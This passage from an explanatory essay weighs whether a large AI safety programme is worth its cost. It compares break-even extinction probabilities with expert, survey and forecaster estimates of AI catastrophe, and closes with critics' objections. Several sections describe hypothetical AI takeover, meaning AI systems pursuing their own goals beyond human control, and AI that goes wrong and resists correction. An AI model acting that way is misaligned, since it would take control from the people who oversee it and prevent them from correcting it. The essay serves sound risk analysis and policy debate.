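| 0.1% yearly rate (Stern) | 25.7 | 0.032% |

The programme is worth its cost on every position in the table if the risk is 1%, and on none of them if it is 0.02%. Between those levels, the verdict can depend on the weight given to future people. But seven of the twelve positions break even between 0.24% and 0.52%, so the choice between, say, a century horizon and a 1.5% rate rarely changes the verdict. At 0.6%, the programme is worth funding unless future people are given almost no weight. At 0.1%, it is worth funding only on the last two positions.

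The table leaves out positions that put no limit on the future. 100 trillion future people would have about 25,000 times as many life-years as people alive today have left, so a weight of 1% gives a multiplier of about 250 and a break-even of about 1 in 30,000. Someone who holds that view would fund the programme even at 0.02%.

### Recent estimates of the risk

The programme lasts ten years, so the relevant figure is roughly the chance of extinction over the next ten years. Few published estimates give exactly this figure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a probability of extinction tells us little without its time span and assumptions, and estimates differ widely in both.

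The newest expert forecasts come from a panel survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

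AI researchers gave higher numbers in the 2023 survey that Jones cites. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, looks at the 1,321 who estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date attached. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. That adds little evidence, because the models have probably learned the number from what people write. (Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.)

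The wording of such questions can greatly affect the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that two ways of describing full automation produced median dates from researchers more than 69 years apart. Answers about extinction varied less. The survey's organisers report in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four versions of the question all gave medians of 5% or 10%. That survey is now three years old. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes a newer one in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. This suggests that researchers are still concerned, but it doesn't give a probability of extinction.

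Some individuals give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In the same article, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50% with no time frame, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

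In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). He then said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen. He puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

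He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. Wells (2026) quotes him in *Driverless* as thinking it reasonably likely, though not certain, that many people would die.

Other forecasters put the risk far lower. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all of them domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group gave 0.12%, and consisted mainly of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction. Growiec and Prettner list the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at below 0.01%. They also report that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing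 about three percentage points. (A forecaster there has little reason to predict extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the points.)

The last column below converts these estimates to a ten-year period. The conversion uses a straight line between the expert panel's figures for 2030 and 2050, spreads the researchers' 5% evenly over a century, and spreads the other long-range estimates evenly up to 2100.

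| Whose estimate | Outcome and date | Estimate | Over ten years, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 0.36% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 5% | 2.2% |
| AI researchers (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 0.5% |
| Metaculus | Extinction or near-extinction from AI, by 2100 | 3% | 0.4% |
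| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 20% | 2.7% |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI, by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.016% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction, within ten years | Over 10% | Over 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover, within one year | About 10% | At least 10% |

If we treat all these outcomes as extinction, four of the eight estimates justify the programme on every position in the first table, and the sceptical group's estimate doesn't justify it on any. The other three lie between 0.36% and 0.5%, where the verdict depends on the weight given to future generations. For example, someone who agrees with the median AI researcher would reject the programme if they counted only people alive today and fund it if they counted the next century in full.

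That result depends on spreading the risk evenly. If a sixth of the researchers' 5% risk falls within the next ten years, the programme's benefits to people alive today cover its cost. Safety research might also keep reducing the risk after the programme ends, which would be another reason to count more than ten years' worth of risk.

### If some people survive

Treating every catastrophe as extinction overstates the case for the programme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that people live in scattered places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so even the collapse of civilisation needn't kill everyone. The expert panel's definition of catastrophe requires only that a tenth of the world's people die.

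Suppose a share $q$ of the catastrophes that the panel has in mind kill everyone, while the rest kill a tenth of the population and humanity then recovers fully. With a ten-year probability $p$ and a multiplier $m$, the programme is worth more than its cost if

$$p\,\bigl(q\,m + 0.1\,(1-q)\bigr) > 0.83\%$$

At the 2.2% estimate for rapid progress, someone who counts only people alive today should fund the programme if at least 31% of these catastrophes would be extinctions. The threshold falls to 8% with a century horizon that counts whole lives, and to 1% with a 0.1% yearly rate. An estimate that seemed to settle whether to fund the programme may therefore leave the question open, because future people add to the loss only when nobody survives to have descendants.

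Christiano's estimate is high enough that the programme can break even without a takeover killing everyone. At a 10% chance of a takeover, the programme's benefits to people alive today cover its cost if a takeover would kill 8.3% of them on average, even if humanity then recovers.

### What the money would achieve

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work reduces extinction risk. Jones begins by guessing that spending 1% more would lower the probability of extinction by at least 0.01% of its value.

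In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Without new measures, they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of them. With "pragmatic mitigations", only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently expect mitigation to help but leave a lot of risk. However, the study counts either a million deaths or a $100 billion loss as catastrophic, and measures that prevent such a loss may do little to prevent extinction.

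In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The running example needs much lower odds than that. A programme that funded an approach with a one-in-five chance of working would remove a fifth of the risk if nothing else would have worked.

The forecasts also suggest that slower progress could reduce risk by more than the running example does. The expert panel's forecast of the risk by 2050 is 80% lower in the slow scenario than in the rapid one. But slowing AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, so it would cost more than a safety budget.

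Current spending is tiny compared with the running example. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) compares it with Jones's recommended range for the United States, which it puts at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. A shortfall of more than a thousandfold implies that current spending is below $290 million a year if measured against the bottom of that range, or below $1.5 billion if measured against the top. Any such total depends on how much of the work inside AI companies counts as safety. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

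If the best projects get money first, the next few billion dollars should achieve more per dollar than the running example's $3.1 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suggest spending $10 billion on AI over a decade. If only people alive today count, this budget breaks even at a risk of 0.27% when it removes a thousandth of that risk, and at 0.027% when it removes a hundredth. In the second case, the $10 billion would justify its cost at a risk of 0.03% without counting future people. If returns don't diminish at all, the $10 billion removes only about 1/3,100 of the risk, and its threshold is 0.83%, the same as for the $3.1 trillion.

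### If the programme works less well

If the large programme removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, every threshold would rise tenfold, and the contested range would run from 0.32% to 8.3%. Most of the published estimates are in that range. The next table gives the multiplier each estimate requires, again treating every outcome as extinction. A multiplier of 1 means the programme passes even when only people alive today are counted.

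| Whose estimate | Programme removes a tenth of the risk | Programme removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2.3 | 23 |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 1 | 3.8 |
| AI researchers (median) | 1.7 | 17 |
| Metaculus | 2.1 | 21 |
| Concerned group | 1 | 3.1 |
| Sceptical group | 51 | 510 |
| Hubinger and Christiano | 1 | 1 |

With the weaker programme, the choice of weight changes the verdict on spending for five of the eight estimates instead of three. Three of the five need a multiplier of 17 or more to break even, which only a 0.1% rate or a thousand-year horizon gives. The concerned group's estimate needs a multiplier of 3.1, so even people very worried about AI would have to give the next century nearly full weight for the spending to break even.

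Cost affects the thresholds in the same way. A programme that removed a hundredth of the risk for a tenth of the money would have the original thresholds. At the full cost, the verdict depends only on how many percentage points the programme takes off the risk. A cut of 0.083 points is enough to justify the spending even if only people alive today count, and no position in the first table supports the programme if the cut is below about 0.0032 points.

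### Which disagreement is largest

The positions in the first table differ by a factor of 26. The concerned and sceptical groups' probabilities differ by a factor of about 170. In the full list that Growiec and Prettner reproduce, probabilities differ by a factor of nearly 10,000, from LeCun's to Eliezer Yudkowsky's, which is above 95%.

Growiec and Prettner's own breakdown helps explain how estimates get so far apart. They ask for the probability that AI capable of all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if they don't, that it goes wrong later and resists correction:

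$$p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)\,p_4$$

The total is 19% if all four probabilities are 50%, and 0.19% if all four are 10%. Two people who disagree by a factor of five on each probability can therefore disagree by a factor of about 100 on the total. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

Guesses about how effective spending would be vary as much. By Shulman and Thornley's guess, $400 billion would remove about twelve times as much of the risk as Jones's formula implies. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, that $1 billion prevents at least 1% of catastrophes, is about 900 times as optimistic per dollar as Jones's. Some of that gap may come from diminishing returns, because Greaves and MacAskill have carefully targeted spending in mind, while Jones's assumption is about the effect of spending a whole year's GDP.

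For people who hold one of the partial positions, learning more about the risk or about what safety work achieves could change the verdict more than settling the weight would. This doesn't apply to someone deciding between a multiplier of 1 and a multiplier of 25,000, which comes from fully counting the life-years of a hundred trillion future people.

### The objection that the numbers have no basis

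Some critics think nobody should do these calculations. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Growiec and Prettner want far more spent on safety, but they concede that there are no historical precedents or close analogies for estimating the probability, and they decline to give a figure.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, complains more specifically that warnings about AI are vague about the three things risk analysts usually multiply: the chance of a hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helped somebody design a lethal virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, which somebody might eventually have designed without AI. Stronger public health institutions would protect people in either case. This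 is a good argument about where to spend the money, and Shulman and Thornley's package does put most of its budget into pandemics. The argument applies less well to a takeover by AI systems themselves. Benthall discusses that risk too, and would put more money into studying how societies resist domination.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who think speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Break-even estimates can account for this if the cost includes what the money and attention would otherwise have achieved.

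Spending nothing is also a choice, even for someone who refuses to estimate the probability. Judging whether the risk is above or below the break-even probability of 1 in 120 is easier than forecasting it. A critic can fairly reply that nobody can judge even that, and that if a guess were enough, it could justify spending 1% of GDP to prevent any disaster someone imagined.

This reply is more persuasive against larger multipliers. Giving future people more weight means a smaller risk is enough to justify the spending, but smaller risks are harder to judge. At a rate of 0.1%, the verdict depends on whether the risk is above or below about 1 in 3,100, and people have even less evidence for telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 than for telling 1 in 10 from 1 in 100.
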